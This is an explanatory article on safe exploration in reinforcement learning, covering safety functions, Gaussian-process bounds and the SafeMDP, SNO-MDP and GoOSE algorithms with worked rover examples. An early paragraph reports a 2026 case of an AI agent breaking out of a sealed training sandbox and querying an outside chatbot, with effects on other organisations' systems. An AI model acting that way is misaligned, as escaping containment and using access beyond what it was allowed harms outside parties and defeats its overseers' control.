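# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with learned safety functions and externally proposed goals

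## The problem of learning by trial when some errors are not allowed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or acts in a simulation, learns how to behave from the results of its own actions. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent gather experience when some mistakes would destroy it or harm its surroundings. In one family of methods, one component proposes a place for the agent to reach, and a separate component learns which places are safe and keeps the agent inside them.

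The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an *action*, and a *transition* rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state. The environment also returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. It starts without knowing the rewards, and often without knowing the transitions either, so it has to *explore*, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

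Operators might tell a rover to reach a hilltop across unmapped slopes. Its state is the patch of ground under its wheels, its actions are moves to neighbouring patches, and its reward comes at the top. Under epsilon-greedy, a common exploration rule, the agent mostly takes the action it currently rates best and occasionally takes a random one. Random moves in a video game lose a few lives, but one on a hillside may roll the rover over and leave it no second attempt to learn from. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the same rule may crash a helicopter constantly. Software agents can also cause damage. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got out of a sealed environment and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox,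 sends 20 web queries*. The company notified dozens of organisations of unwanted effects on their systems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

### Why a penalty does not prevent the first failure

The obvious remedy, a penalty such as a reward of −1,000 whenever the rover rolls over, affects the agent's estimates only after a rollover has happened. Before then, the rewards collected so far give the agent no reason to prefer an unvisited flat patch to an unvisited steep one. García and Fernández make the general point that, without prior knowledge, an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable.

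Their experiments show how many failures the labelling can require. They compared their own method with an earlier one by Geibel and Wysotzki, which uses failures as training data to learn the probability that a state leads to failure, and weighs that probability against the state's value. In simulated helicopter hovering, the earlier method learned the risk only at around episode 3,000, after which crashes fell considerably. In a business simulation, where failure meant bankruptcy, it did not go bankrupt often enough to learn the risk at all.

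A penalty has another weakness, even after the agent has finished learning. The agent maximises its average reward, so a large gain can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Suppose reaching the hilltop earns 100 points and a rollover loses 1,000. A route with a 5 per cent chance of a rollover then earns an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points, so the agent prefers it to staying still, which earns nothing. A bigger penalty reduces the risk of a rollover that the agent will accept, but never to zero.

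A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety apart from reward. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to undesirable states and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$E\Big[\sum_t c(x_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $d$ is a budget. Nobody has to guess an exchange rate between hilltops and wrecks any more. The limit still applies to an expectation, though. With a cost of 1 per rollover and a budget of 0.05, a policy that wrecks the rover in one run out of twenty is fully compliant.

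A per-step constraint is stricter because it requires every state along the way to be safe, so good runs cannot make up for a bad one. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adopt this version in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, and criticise risk-minimising methods for not treating safety as a hard constraint. Their own guarantee holds only "with high probability" because the agent judges safety from noisy readings. The remaining probability accounts for misleading readings and does not permit a policy to take an unsafe short cut deliberately.

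It also matters whether the constraint applies during the search or only to its result. Bayesian optimisation is a technique for finding the best setting of a system from few trials. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) points out that some versions try unsafe settings while searching for one that satisfies a constraint. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a team with only one rover could lose it before finding a safe route to the hilltop.

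### The safety function, the proposer and the executor

A *safety function* $q$ assigns a number $q(x)$ to every state $x$, and the agent does not know $q$ at the start. A state is safe when $q(x) \ge 0$, and a *violation* is a visit to a state where $q(x) < 0$. For a rover that loses its grip on anything steeper than 20 degrees, $q$ can be 20 minus the slope in degrees, so a 14-degree slope has a value of 6 and a 26-degree slope has a value of −6. Conventions vary between papers. Turchetta and colleagues, in 2016, required the safety value to lie above a threshold $h$, and subtracting $h$ from that value gives the condition used here. If a paper uses positive numbers for danger, reversing the sign gives the same convention.

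The *proposer* names the state or region to reach, without considering safety. It can be a person, another algorithm or the task itself. Turchetta and colleagues call it the oracle in their 2019 paper. The *executor* learns about $q$ and decides where the agent may go. In the running example, the operators who choose the hilltop are the proposer, and the onboard software is the executor. The software may reject the direct route up and measure some nearby ground first, then either find another route or conclude that it cannot show the hilltop to be safe.

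### What the executor has to assume

An executor with no prior knowledge cannot begin safely. If the rover knows nothing about the ground around it, its first move may be fatal. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues) and both papers by Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume an initial set of safe states, the *seed set*. For the rover, this might be the flat landing site.

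The seed set only provides a safe place to start. If $q$ can jump arbitrarily from one patch to the next, a reading of 6 here could become −30 a metre away, and the only way to find out is to drive there. A crevasse is a discontinuity of this kind, and Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as their example of a case where the task is impossible.

So the executor also needs *regularity*, the assumption that similar states have similar safety values. The simplest way to state it is with a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast $q$ changes with distance:

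$$|q(x) - q(x')| \le L\, d(x, x'),$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two states. Knowledge about one patch now restricts what can be true of the patches around it. If $q$ is exactly 6 at some point and changes by at most half a degree per metre, every patch within 12 metres is safe. If it can change by a full degree per metre, the radius shrinks to 6.

Bıyık and colleagues apply the idea to movement instead of to a safety function. They assume that taking the same action from similar states, or similar actions from the same state, leads to similar states. A state counts as safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to the seed set. They use no statistical estimate, so their guarantee is deterministic as long as the constants are right. They note that constants larger than necessary preserve the guarantee but make exploration less efficient. If the constants are too small,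 the executor will approve ground for which it has no evidence. $L$ must be supplied as an input because the rover's readings on safe ground cannot prove that the terrain outside is equally gentle, however many it collects.

### From two measurements to a bound

Sensors are noisy, so the executor never learns $q(x)$ exactly. Both papers by Turchetta and colleagues deal with this through a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at each point together with an uncertainty. The designer supplies a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, a formula for how closely the values of $q$ at two points vary together, which commonly falls off with distance. Suppose the agent has taken $t$ readings, collected in a list $\mathbf{y}_t$, with noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$, and suppose the model expects $q$ to be zero on average before any data arrive. The prediction at a point $x$ then has mean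 and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured points, $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values among the measured points, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at $k(x,x)$ and falls as the agent takes more readings near $x$. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the agent has measured.

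The executor turns the prediction into a lower and an upper confidence bound,

$$l_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where the *confidence multiplier* $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations of uncertainty to allow for. (The 2016 paper writes the multiplier as the square root of $\beta$.) Both papers keep the tightest bounds found so far, so a later reading can raise a lower bound but never reduce it.

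In a small invented example, the landing site touches a straight track at 0 and 10 metres, where the rover measures slopes of 14 and 16 degrees, giving readings of 6 and 4. The kernel is $100\exp(-d^2/200)$, with distance $d$ in metres, the noise variance is 1, and $\beta = 2$. Before any reading, the model gives $q$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 everywhere, which corresponds to a slope of 20 degrees, give or take 10.

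The midpoint is 5 metres from each reading. Its kernel value with each measured point is 88.25, and the kernel value between the two measured points is 60.65. The readings get equal weight by symmetry, 88.25 / (100 + 1 + 60.65) = 0.5459. The mean is 0.5459 × (6 + 4) = 5.46. The variance is 100 − 2 × 0.5459 × 88.25 = 3.65, so the standard deviation is 1.91, and the lower bound is 5.46 − 2 × 1.91 = 1.64. The same formulas give the other rows below.

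| Position on the track | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, between the readings | 5.46 | 1.91 | 1.64 | 9.28 |
| 10 m, at the second reading | 3.99 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 5.98 |
| 20 m, beyond both readings | 1.13 | 7.45 | −13.77 | 16.02 |

The lower bound at the midpoint is positive, so the executor may send the rover there even though it has never taken a measurement there. At 20 metres the model's best estimate is still above zero, but the lower bound is far below zero, so the rover has to stay away. States with a positive lower bound form the *certified safe set*, and the agent may visit only these. States with a positive upper bound, such as the point at 20 metres, form the *possibly safe set*, from which the proposer may draw its goals.

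The Lipschitz constant can extend a lower bound at one point to nearby points. The executor certifies $x'$ if some certified $x$ satisfies $l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0$. If $L$ is half a degree per metre, the executor can use the lower bound of 2.01 degrees at the second reading to certify another 4 metres of track.

The executor's caution depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the lower bound at the midpoint drops to −0.27, and the same two readings are no longer enough to certify it. The kernel matters at least as much. Both papers assume that $q$ has a bounded norm in the space of functions that the kernel defines, which means $q$ can be no rougher than the kernel allows. On terrain that breaks this assumption, the formulas still return a narrow interval, but it may be centered on the wrong value.

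### Getting back, and handing back control

A rover can drive into a crater without tipping over and then be stuck there because every way out is too steep to climb. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on this danger. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is eventually reversible. This assumption is false for systems that can break or get stuck.

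Their replacement uses a probability distribution over possible environments. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the operators recall the agent at a random moment, a return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. The same return policy must work across all the environments the agent considers possible. For example, a rover may be unable to return reliably even if every possible environment contains a way home, because the route runs left in some and right in others. Planning with the average of the possible environments also fails, since a policy can look safe in the average and be unsafe under the actual uncertainty.

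Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore optimise a pessimistic substitute. They replace the uncertain transitions with their averages and subtract a correction that grows with the uncertainty. They first compute the best return policy and then the best exploration policy, with the probability of return as the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. The agent repeats the computation after each step to include new observations.

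They tested this in simulation on a 2-by-1-kilometre stretch of Martian terrain, where the rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45. They measured success by the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty about the map, over 15,000 steps. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and achieved a reduction of 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Each step took 5.86 seconds to compute at the 0.98 level, against 1.62 without the constraint. Some caution therefore improved exploration on this terrain, because a stuck rover cannot gather new information. But δ limits only the average risk over possible environments and runs. The setting that produced the best map, 0.70, allowed a 30 per cent chance that the rover could not return, and a level of 1.0 was not achievable on this terrain.

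Moldovan and Abbeel also argued against defining safety by a set of safe states. When movement involves chance, the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger may depend on how often the agent visits that state. Turchetta and colleagues still use a set of safe states, but avoid this objection by assuming that movement is known and free of chance. They also add a *return condition*, which requires a safe path from any state the agent visits back to states already certified.

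García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL, instead requires an existing baseline controller that performs the task safely but poorly. The agent first imitates this baseline and stores each state it visits with the action taken there. A risk function then assigns each new state a 0 if it lies within a set distance of a stored state and a 1 otherwise. When the risk is 0, the agent repeats the stored action with a little random noise to search for improvements. When it is 1, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a familiar state. Unlike $q$, this risk function measures familiarity, so the method assumes that states within the set distance of safe ones are also safe.

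The amount of exploratory noise determines the trade-off between safety and learning. In a simulated parking task, small amounts caused no collisions but brought little improvement over the baseline. A hundred times as much noise gave the highest reward but caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. Another tenfold increase caused more collisions and lowered the reward. In another test, García and Fernández turned off the exploratory noise and tripled the random error in the car's steering. Under a policy that had previously caused no collisions, the car now hit the wall repeatedly because the extra error carried it out of the region it had learned.

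PI-SRL requires a controller that can already complete the task, and for many tasks there is none. Turchetta and colleagues say their algorithm, SafeMDP, differs because it needs no backup controller, only a seed set that it enlarges step by step.

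## Mapping the safe region first: SafeMDP and its successors

SafeMDP maps unknown ground while keeping the agent off the dangerous parts. The agent has no assigned destination and takes readings to enlarge the certified safe set until further readings cannot add to it. Turchetta and colleagues developed SafeMDP from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and three colleagues published in 2015.

SafeOpt searches for the best setting of a system, such as the controller parameters of a quadrotor drone, without trying any setting that violates an unknown safety constraint. It starts with settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to judge which others are safe enough to try. It can try these in any order, so an engineer can switch the drone from one pair of parameters to a very different pair without testing any in between. A rover, however, can measure a patch of ground only by driving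 there across other patches, and it then has to drive away. SafeMDP adds these two requirements to SafeOpt's method.

### One round of the algorithm

At the start of round $t$ the agent has a certified safe set $\hat S_{t-1}$, which in the first round is the seed set. It extends the lower bounds with the Lipschitz constant as before, which gives the set

$$S_t = \{x : l_t(x') - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \text{ for some } x' \in \hat S_{t-1}\}.$$

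$S_t$ takes no account of movement, so it may include a gentle patch on the far side of a ravine. The algorithm therefore applies two operators that use the transition function $f(x,a)$, which gives the state that follows action $a$ in state $x$. The reaching operator adds every state that is one action away from a set $S$:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{f(x,a) : x \in S\}.$$

The returning operator starts from a target set $T$ and adds the states in $S$ from which one action leads into $T$:

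$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,T) = T \cup \{x \in S : f(x,a) \in T \text{ for some } a\}.$$

Applying it again and again, until no more states enter, gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S,T)$. This is the set of all states from which a path of any length leads to $T$ without leaving $S$ on the way. The new certified set contains the states that pass all three tests:

$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1}).$$

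So the certified set can grow by only one step of travel per round, while the way back may be as long as necessary.

Next the agent chooses where to take a reading from among the *expanders*, the certified states where a good enough reading would enlarge $S_t$. A certified state $x$ is an expander if $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0$ for at least one state $x'$ outside $S_t$. The condition uses the upper bound $u_t(x)$ because that is the most favourable plausible reading at $x$. The agent picks the expander with the widest interval between its lower and upper bounds, since a single noisy reading gives the most information there. It drives to that state along the shortest safe path, takes the reading and updates the Gaussian process. Exploration ends when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are no wider than a tolerance $\epsilon$.

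### A chain of cells

Suppose five cells, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row one unit apart. The agent can step in either direction, the seed set contains only cell 0, and $L$ is 0.5. For simplicity, assume each reading leaves an interval 0.2 wide.

| Cell measured | Lower bound | Upper bound | Cells ahead that the lower bound supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 (1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7) and 2 (1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2) |
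| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | none (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 at cell 4) |

The reading at cell 0 shows that cells 1 and 2 are safe. The agent can enter only cell 1 for now, because cell 2 is two moves from the seed set. It measures cell 1, and in the next round cell 2 also passes the reaching test. The reading at cell 2 then lets the agent enter cell 3.

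The lower bound of 0.2 at cell 3 is too small to support a step of one unit. The upper bound of 0.4 is also too small, so cell 3 is not an expander. Cell 2 is not an expander either, because it would need an upper bound of 1.0 to reach cell 4. No expanders remain, so exploration stops. If the upper bound at cell 3 were 0.6, the agent would keep measuring that cell until the upper bound fell below 0.5, the lower bound rose to 0.5, or the interval shrank to $\epsilon$.

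The example could also include a hollow one unit to the side of cell 1, which the rover can drive into but not out of. The lower bound of 0.9 at cell 1 leaves the hollow a margin of 0.4, so it belongs to $S_t$, and it is only one move from a certified cell. It fails the return test because no action leads out of it, so the agent does not enter. A conference reviewer of the 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent that is always in a safe state should need to return to one. The return test is needed here because entering the hollow would end the rover's exploration, even though it would not damage the rover. Moldovan and Abbeel give the everyday example of a skier who avoids a valley because it has no lift back up.

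If the hollow had an exit on its far side that led round to cell 2, the algorithm would admit the hollow once the ground along that exit was in $S_t$, even if the agent had never driven that way.

### What the theorem guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best that any cautious explorer could do. They define an expansion operator that uses the true safety function in place of the lower bound:

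$$R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : q(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the accuracy to which the explorer can learn $q$. This operator is combined with the reaching and returning tests and applied repeatedly, starting from the seed set $S_0$, until the set stops growing. The result, $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, is the largest region that an explorer with that accuracy could certify. With perfect accuracy, the region would be $\bar R_0(S_0)$.

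The theorem gives two guarantees that hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. Every state the agent visits is safe, and after a finite number of readings, the certified set contains all of $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$.

In the chain example, the region that the theorem guarantees the agent will explore depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$. Suppose the true values at cells 0 to 3 are 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, cell 3 is inside the guaranteed region, because 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, the result is −0.1, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will find cell 3. Cell 4 is outside the region at any tolerance. Its true value could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so it may well be safe, but the agent can't prove this from measurements at cells 0 to 3. "Complete" exploration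 therefore covers only the cells that an agent could prove safe using the given $L$ and measurements at cells it already knows are safe.

The number of readings that the theorem allows for depends on the size of the region and on the tolerance. It is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t \gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the sensor noise, and $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ readings could reveal about $q$. Halving the tolerance makes the right-hand side four times as large. The $\gamma_t$ term is larger for a safety function that can change quickly, so rough ground needs more readings. The bound counts readings only, and the agent usually makes many more moves than readings.

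The guarantee also requires very wide confidence intervals. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the roughness of $q$, and the interval extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the mean. At the hundredth reading, with $\delta$ at 0.05, the second term is about 131,700 times $\gamma_t$. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the executor would have to allow for some 363 standard deviations of uncertainty. An agent that followed this formula would hardly leave its seed set in any practical amount of time.

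The theorem assumes that the designer knows $L$ and $B$, that the noise has a known limit, and that the seed states are safe and connected to one another by safe paths. The seed can be a single state where the agent can stay put. The theorem also assumes that the number of states is finite and that transitions are deterministic and known to the agent, so random movement needs a different method.

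A conference reviewer doubted that the algorithm would be very useful in practice, since designers rarely know $L$ beforehand and choosing the highest plausible value slows exploration. In the chain, raising $L$ to 1.0 means the reading at cell 0 supports only cell 1, and the lower bound of 0.9 at cell 1 no longer supports cell 2. The same reviewer pointed out that no finite $L$ exists for some hazards, such as hitting an obstacle, where a safety function that records only collisions jumps on contact. A designer can sometimes avoid the jump by using the distance to the obstacle as the safety function, but this requires a sensor that can measure it from afar.

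### The test on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, using satellite images to map a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. Each state was a patch one metre square, much smaller than the 20-metre patches that Moldovan and Abbeel had used, and the rover could move to any of the four neighbouring patches. It started on fairly level ground. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

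The simulated rover was based on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The limit in the experiment was 25 degrees, to leave a margin. On one-metre patches, this allows a rise of about 0.47 metres per move. The safety value of a move is 0.47 minus the rise, so a climb of 0.6 metres has a value of −0.13, while the same move downhill has a value of 1.07. Because safety depends on the action as well as the state, an extra state is added for each action, which the agent passes through on its way to the next patch. The safety value is assigned to that extra state, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

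SafeMDP ran for 525 rounds alongside four cruder strategies, and a run ended early if the rover attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP attempted none and explored more than 80 per cent of the ground that the rover could safely reach. It did not explore some safe ground near the crater, where the model would have needed more data.

Three of the other strategies each left out one part of the algorithm. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place from which no safe path led to its next target. Without the safety constraint, it followed a path over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it ignored expanders and measured the most uncertain safe move instead, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

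These comparisons are good evidence that each part of the algorithm is needed, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment did not use the theorem's settings. The experiment used a fixed $\beta_t$ of 2, which by the paper's formula means about 1.4 standard deviations. The agent also judged safety directly from the Gaussian process and used $L$ only to find expanders. The paper explains that a guarantee over a whole run makes the agent very conservative, and that this choice aims at safety in each round separately. If each of 525 rounds carried an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, however, the chance of at least one error would be 99.5 per cent. Errors on neighbouring ground are not independent, so this figure does not estimate the rover's risk, but it shows why safety in each round is weak evidence of safety over a whole mission.

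Achieving both safety and good coverage on this map required tuning the kernel settings, and a reviewer asked how anyone could choose such values before knowing the heights. The paper also claims that SafeMDP matches Moldovan and Abbeel's method with less computation. Two reviewers wanted a comparison, but the paper does not include one.

### Collecting reward inside the safe region

Operators usually send a rover to collect something, not just to map safe ground, and a policy that optimizes only for safety might never move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends the approach to an agent that has to learn both where it is safe and where the reward lies. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, models safety and reward with separate Gaussian processes. As in SafeMDP, the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

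The agent first explores to learn which states are safe. In each round, it takes the most uncertain expander as a temporary goal and follows the shortest path there through the certified set, updating both models on the way. Once it has finished expanding the set, it treats the set as fixed and looks for the best policy inside it. It assumes that each state's reward is at the top of its confidence interval, which leads it to visit poorly known states until their estimates settle. This split makes planning easier because the boundary no longer moves while the agent is optimising.

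Deciding when to stop expanding is difficult. SafeMDP waits until the intervals at all the expanders are narrow, which can take a great many moves, and the agent doesn't try to collect reward during that time. Wachi and Sui propose a test that can end exploration sooner. The agent plans over the whole possibly safe set, treating every state in it as safe. It uses the lowest plausible reward for certified states and the highest for all the others. If the best plan stays inside the certified set, nothing outside can be worth exploring, and the agent stops expanding.

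For example, suppose the rover's best certified patch is worth at least 5 points, and the uncertified point at 20 metres in the earlier track example is worth at most 8. If only the next step counts, the plan leads outside the certified region and exploration continues. If the uncertified point were worth at most 4, exploration would end.

This test counts the full reward of every state that might be safe, however doubtful its safety is. A second version multiplies the reward by the probability that the state is safe. At 20 metres, the model had a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 7.45, so the probability that $q$ is at least zero is about 56 per cent. This reduces the reward from 8 points to about 4.5, less than the 5 available inside the safe region, so the agent stops exploring. Wachi and Sui prove that the first test preserves a guarantee of near-optimal reward, which the second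 version loses. Neither version affects the safety guarantee, because they change only how long the agent explores.

Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, counting slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe and using an invented reward that varied smoothly across the grid. The table gives the total reward each method collected, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge of safety and reward would have collected.

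| Method | Share of reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, stopping test weighted by probability | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, original stopping test | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method by Wachi and others | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

SafeMDP scored low, as expected, because it ignores reward. Early stopping raised SNO-MDP's share of the attainable reward from 0.49 to 0.78, so surveying the whole safe region had forfeited more than a quarter of that reward. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP also did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which explores safety and seeks reward at the same time but has no guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy. SNO-MDP's near-optimality guarantee applies to the policy the agent eventually reaches, and the theorem exempts the time spent getting there.

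None of the methods took an unsafe action, either here or in a second experiment on randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. These results are encouraging, but they can't be used to rank the methods on safety. The experiments also fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, as Turchetta and colleagues had done, so they did not test the safety theorem with the $\beta_t$ it specifies.

### The cost of a complete map

In both theorems, the required effort grows with the size of the whole region the agent can safely reach. Wachi and Sui count moves instead of readings, and they also multiply by the region's diameter, roughly the number of moves between its two most distant states. Neither formula depends on where the operators' goals are.

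Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always measuring the most uncertain expander can make the agent travel far between measurements, and one reviewer worried that the robot might swing back and forth between distant extremes. Suppose a row of cells has ten safe cells on each side of the start. If the most uncertain cell alternates between left and right, one cell further out on each side every time, the agent makes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 moves to measure all twenty. Exploring one side and then the other would take 30. If the operators only wanted the agent to reach the last cell on the right, 10 moves would be enough.

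Mapping the safe region first may be worthwhile when the map is the purpose of the mission, or when a team expects to send the rover to many places and can reuse the map. If the rover has only one destination, most of the measurements are unnecessary. Early-stopping tests end the mapping sooner, but until the test succeeds, the agent still drives to the most uncertain expander, even if the reward lies in the other direction. With an externally supplied goal, the executor could choose measurements that help it reach that goal.

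## Learning only what the goal requires: GoOSE

Turchetta and colleagues introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) in a 2019 paper. The algorithm receives a destination from a proposer and measures a location only when the result could help determine whether the agent can safely go to that destination. Any existing search algorithm can serve as the proposer, because GoOSE checks every proposal before the agent acts on it.

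The paper treats a search as a graph in which each node is something the agent might try and the edges show what it may try next. For a rover, the nodes are patches of ground and the edges are moves between neighbouring patches. In SafeOpt's problem of tuning a drone, every node connects to every other. Both problems involve two unknown functions: an objective $f$, such as the scientific interest of a patch or the steadiness of the drone, and a safety function $q$. The proposer searches for good values of $f$, while the executor has to learn $q$. GoOSE aims to solve the proposer's problem with as few readings of $q$ as possible.

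### The certified set and the possibly safe set

GoOSE certifies states with the same Lipschitz rule and reaching and returning tests as SafeMDP. SafeMDP applies them once per round, while GoOSE repeats them until the certified set stops growing. In a chain of $m$ cells where each cell's lower bound is high enough to certify the next cell, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one. Both methods eventually certify the same set.

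GoOSE also computes the possibly safe set. Starting from a set $S$ of certified states, it applies the Lipschitz rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one:

$$o_t^{\epsilon}(S) = \{x : u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \epsilon \ge 0 \text{ for some } z \in S\}.$$

The executor again removes states with no safe way in or out, and repeats both operations until nothing changes. The resulting set contains every state that the executor might eventually certify if $q$ turned out to be as high as the data allow. It can extend far beyond the certified set, because unmeasured states usually have high upper bounds, which let the executor include states farther out. The tolerance $\epsilon$ appears in the formula because noisy readings determine $q$ only to a limited accuracy. The executor excludes any state that it could certify only with a more accurate value than that.

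### The main loop

The designer supplies the Lipschitz constant, the seed set, the graph, the proposer and the tolerance. At the start, the certified set $\hat S_0$ is the seed set, with a lower bound of zero at each seed state, and the possibly safe set $\hat O_0$ contains every state. GoOSE then repeats the following steps.

1. The proposer names a state $x^*$ from the possibly safe set.
2. If $x^*$ is not in the certified set, the executor takes one reading of $q$ at a certified state.
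3. The executor recomputes both sets with the new reading. If $x^*$ is still uncertain, it goes back to step 2.
4. If $x^*$ has dropped out of the possibly safe set, the executor strikes it out and goes back to step 1.
5. If $x^*$ is in the certified set, the agent tries it, observes $f$ there and passes the result to the proposer, which uses it to choose its next state.

When the executor rules out a proposed state, the proposer has fewer states to choose from but gets no new value of $f$, because the agent never visited that state. As with SafeMDP, the state may be safe but impossible to certify from the states the agent can measure.

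### Choosing the next reading

A second procedure carries out step 2. It begins with the certified states that are still worth measuring, which are those with an interval wider than the tolerance:

$$W_t = \{x \in \hat S_t : u_t(x) - l_t(x) > \epsilon\}.$$

Next it gives a priority $h(x)$ to each state outside the certified region whose safety is still uncertain. A high priority means that learning about $x$ should help to settle the proposal. Let $A_t(\alpha)$ be the uncertain states with priority $\alpha$. For each priority level, the executor collects the measurable states that could certify one of them directly:

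$$G_t(\alpha) = \{x \in W_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0 \text{ for some } z \in A_t(\alpha)\}.$$

GoOSE starts at the highest priority and moves down until it finds a level where $G_t(\alpha)$ is not empty. It measures the state with the widest interval in that group, then updates the Gaussian process. If every group is empty, no further measurement can help, and the next update of the two sets determines the outcome of the proposal.

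SafeMDP also measures the most uncertain expander, but it chooses from all the expanders around the edge of its certified set. If every uncertain state has the same priority, GoOSE chooses the same readings as SafeMDP.

The designer is free to choose the priority function. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving each edge of the graph a positive cost and setting

$$h(x) = -c(x, x^*, \hat O_t),$$

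where $c$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to the proposal through the possibly safe set. The cost is infinite if no such path exists. With equal edge costs, the executor works outwards along the shortest route that might be safe. The designer could instead make edges cheap where a reading says a lot about $x^*$, or make long jumps expensive so that the route advances in small steps that are easy to certify.

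### A chain with a second branch

The earlier chain example had cells 0 to 4 in a row, with $L = 0.5$, a seed set containing only cell 0, and readings that each left an interval 0.2 wide. Suppose four more cells, −1 to −4, extend left from cell 0, with safety values that mirror those on the right. The tolerance is 0.2, so the executor never needs to measure a cell twice. Every move costs the same. An unmeasured cell has an upper bound of 2.0 until nearby readings lower it, and its lower bound is too low to certify anything. The proposer names cell 4.

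| Reading | Lower and upper bound | Certified cells afterwards | Is cell 4 still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 1.2 and 1.4 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Cell 2 | 0.6 and 0.8 | −2 to 3 | Yes |
| Cell 3 | 0.2 and 0.4 | −2 to 3 | No |

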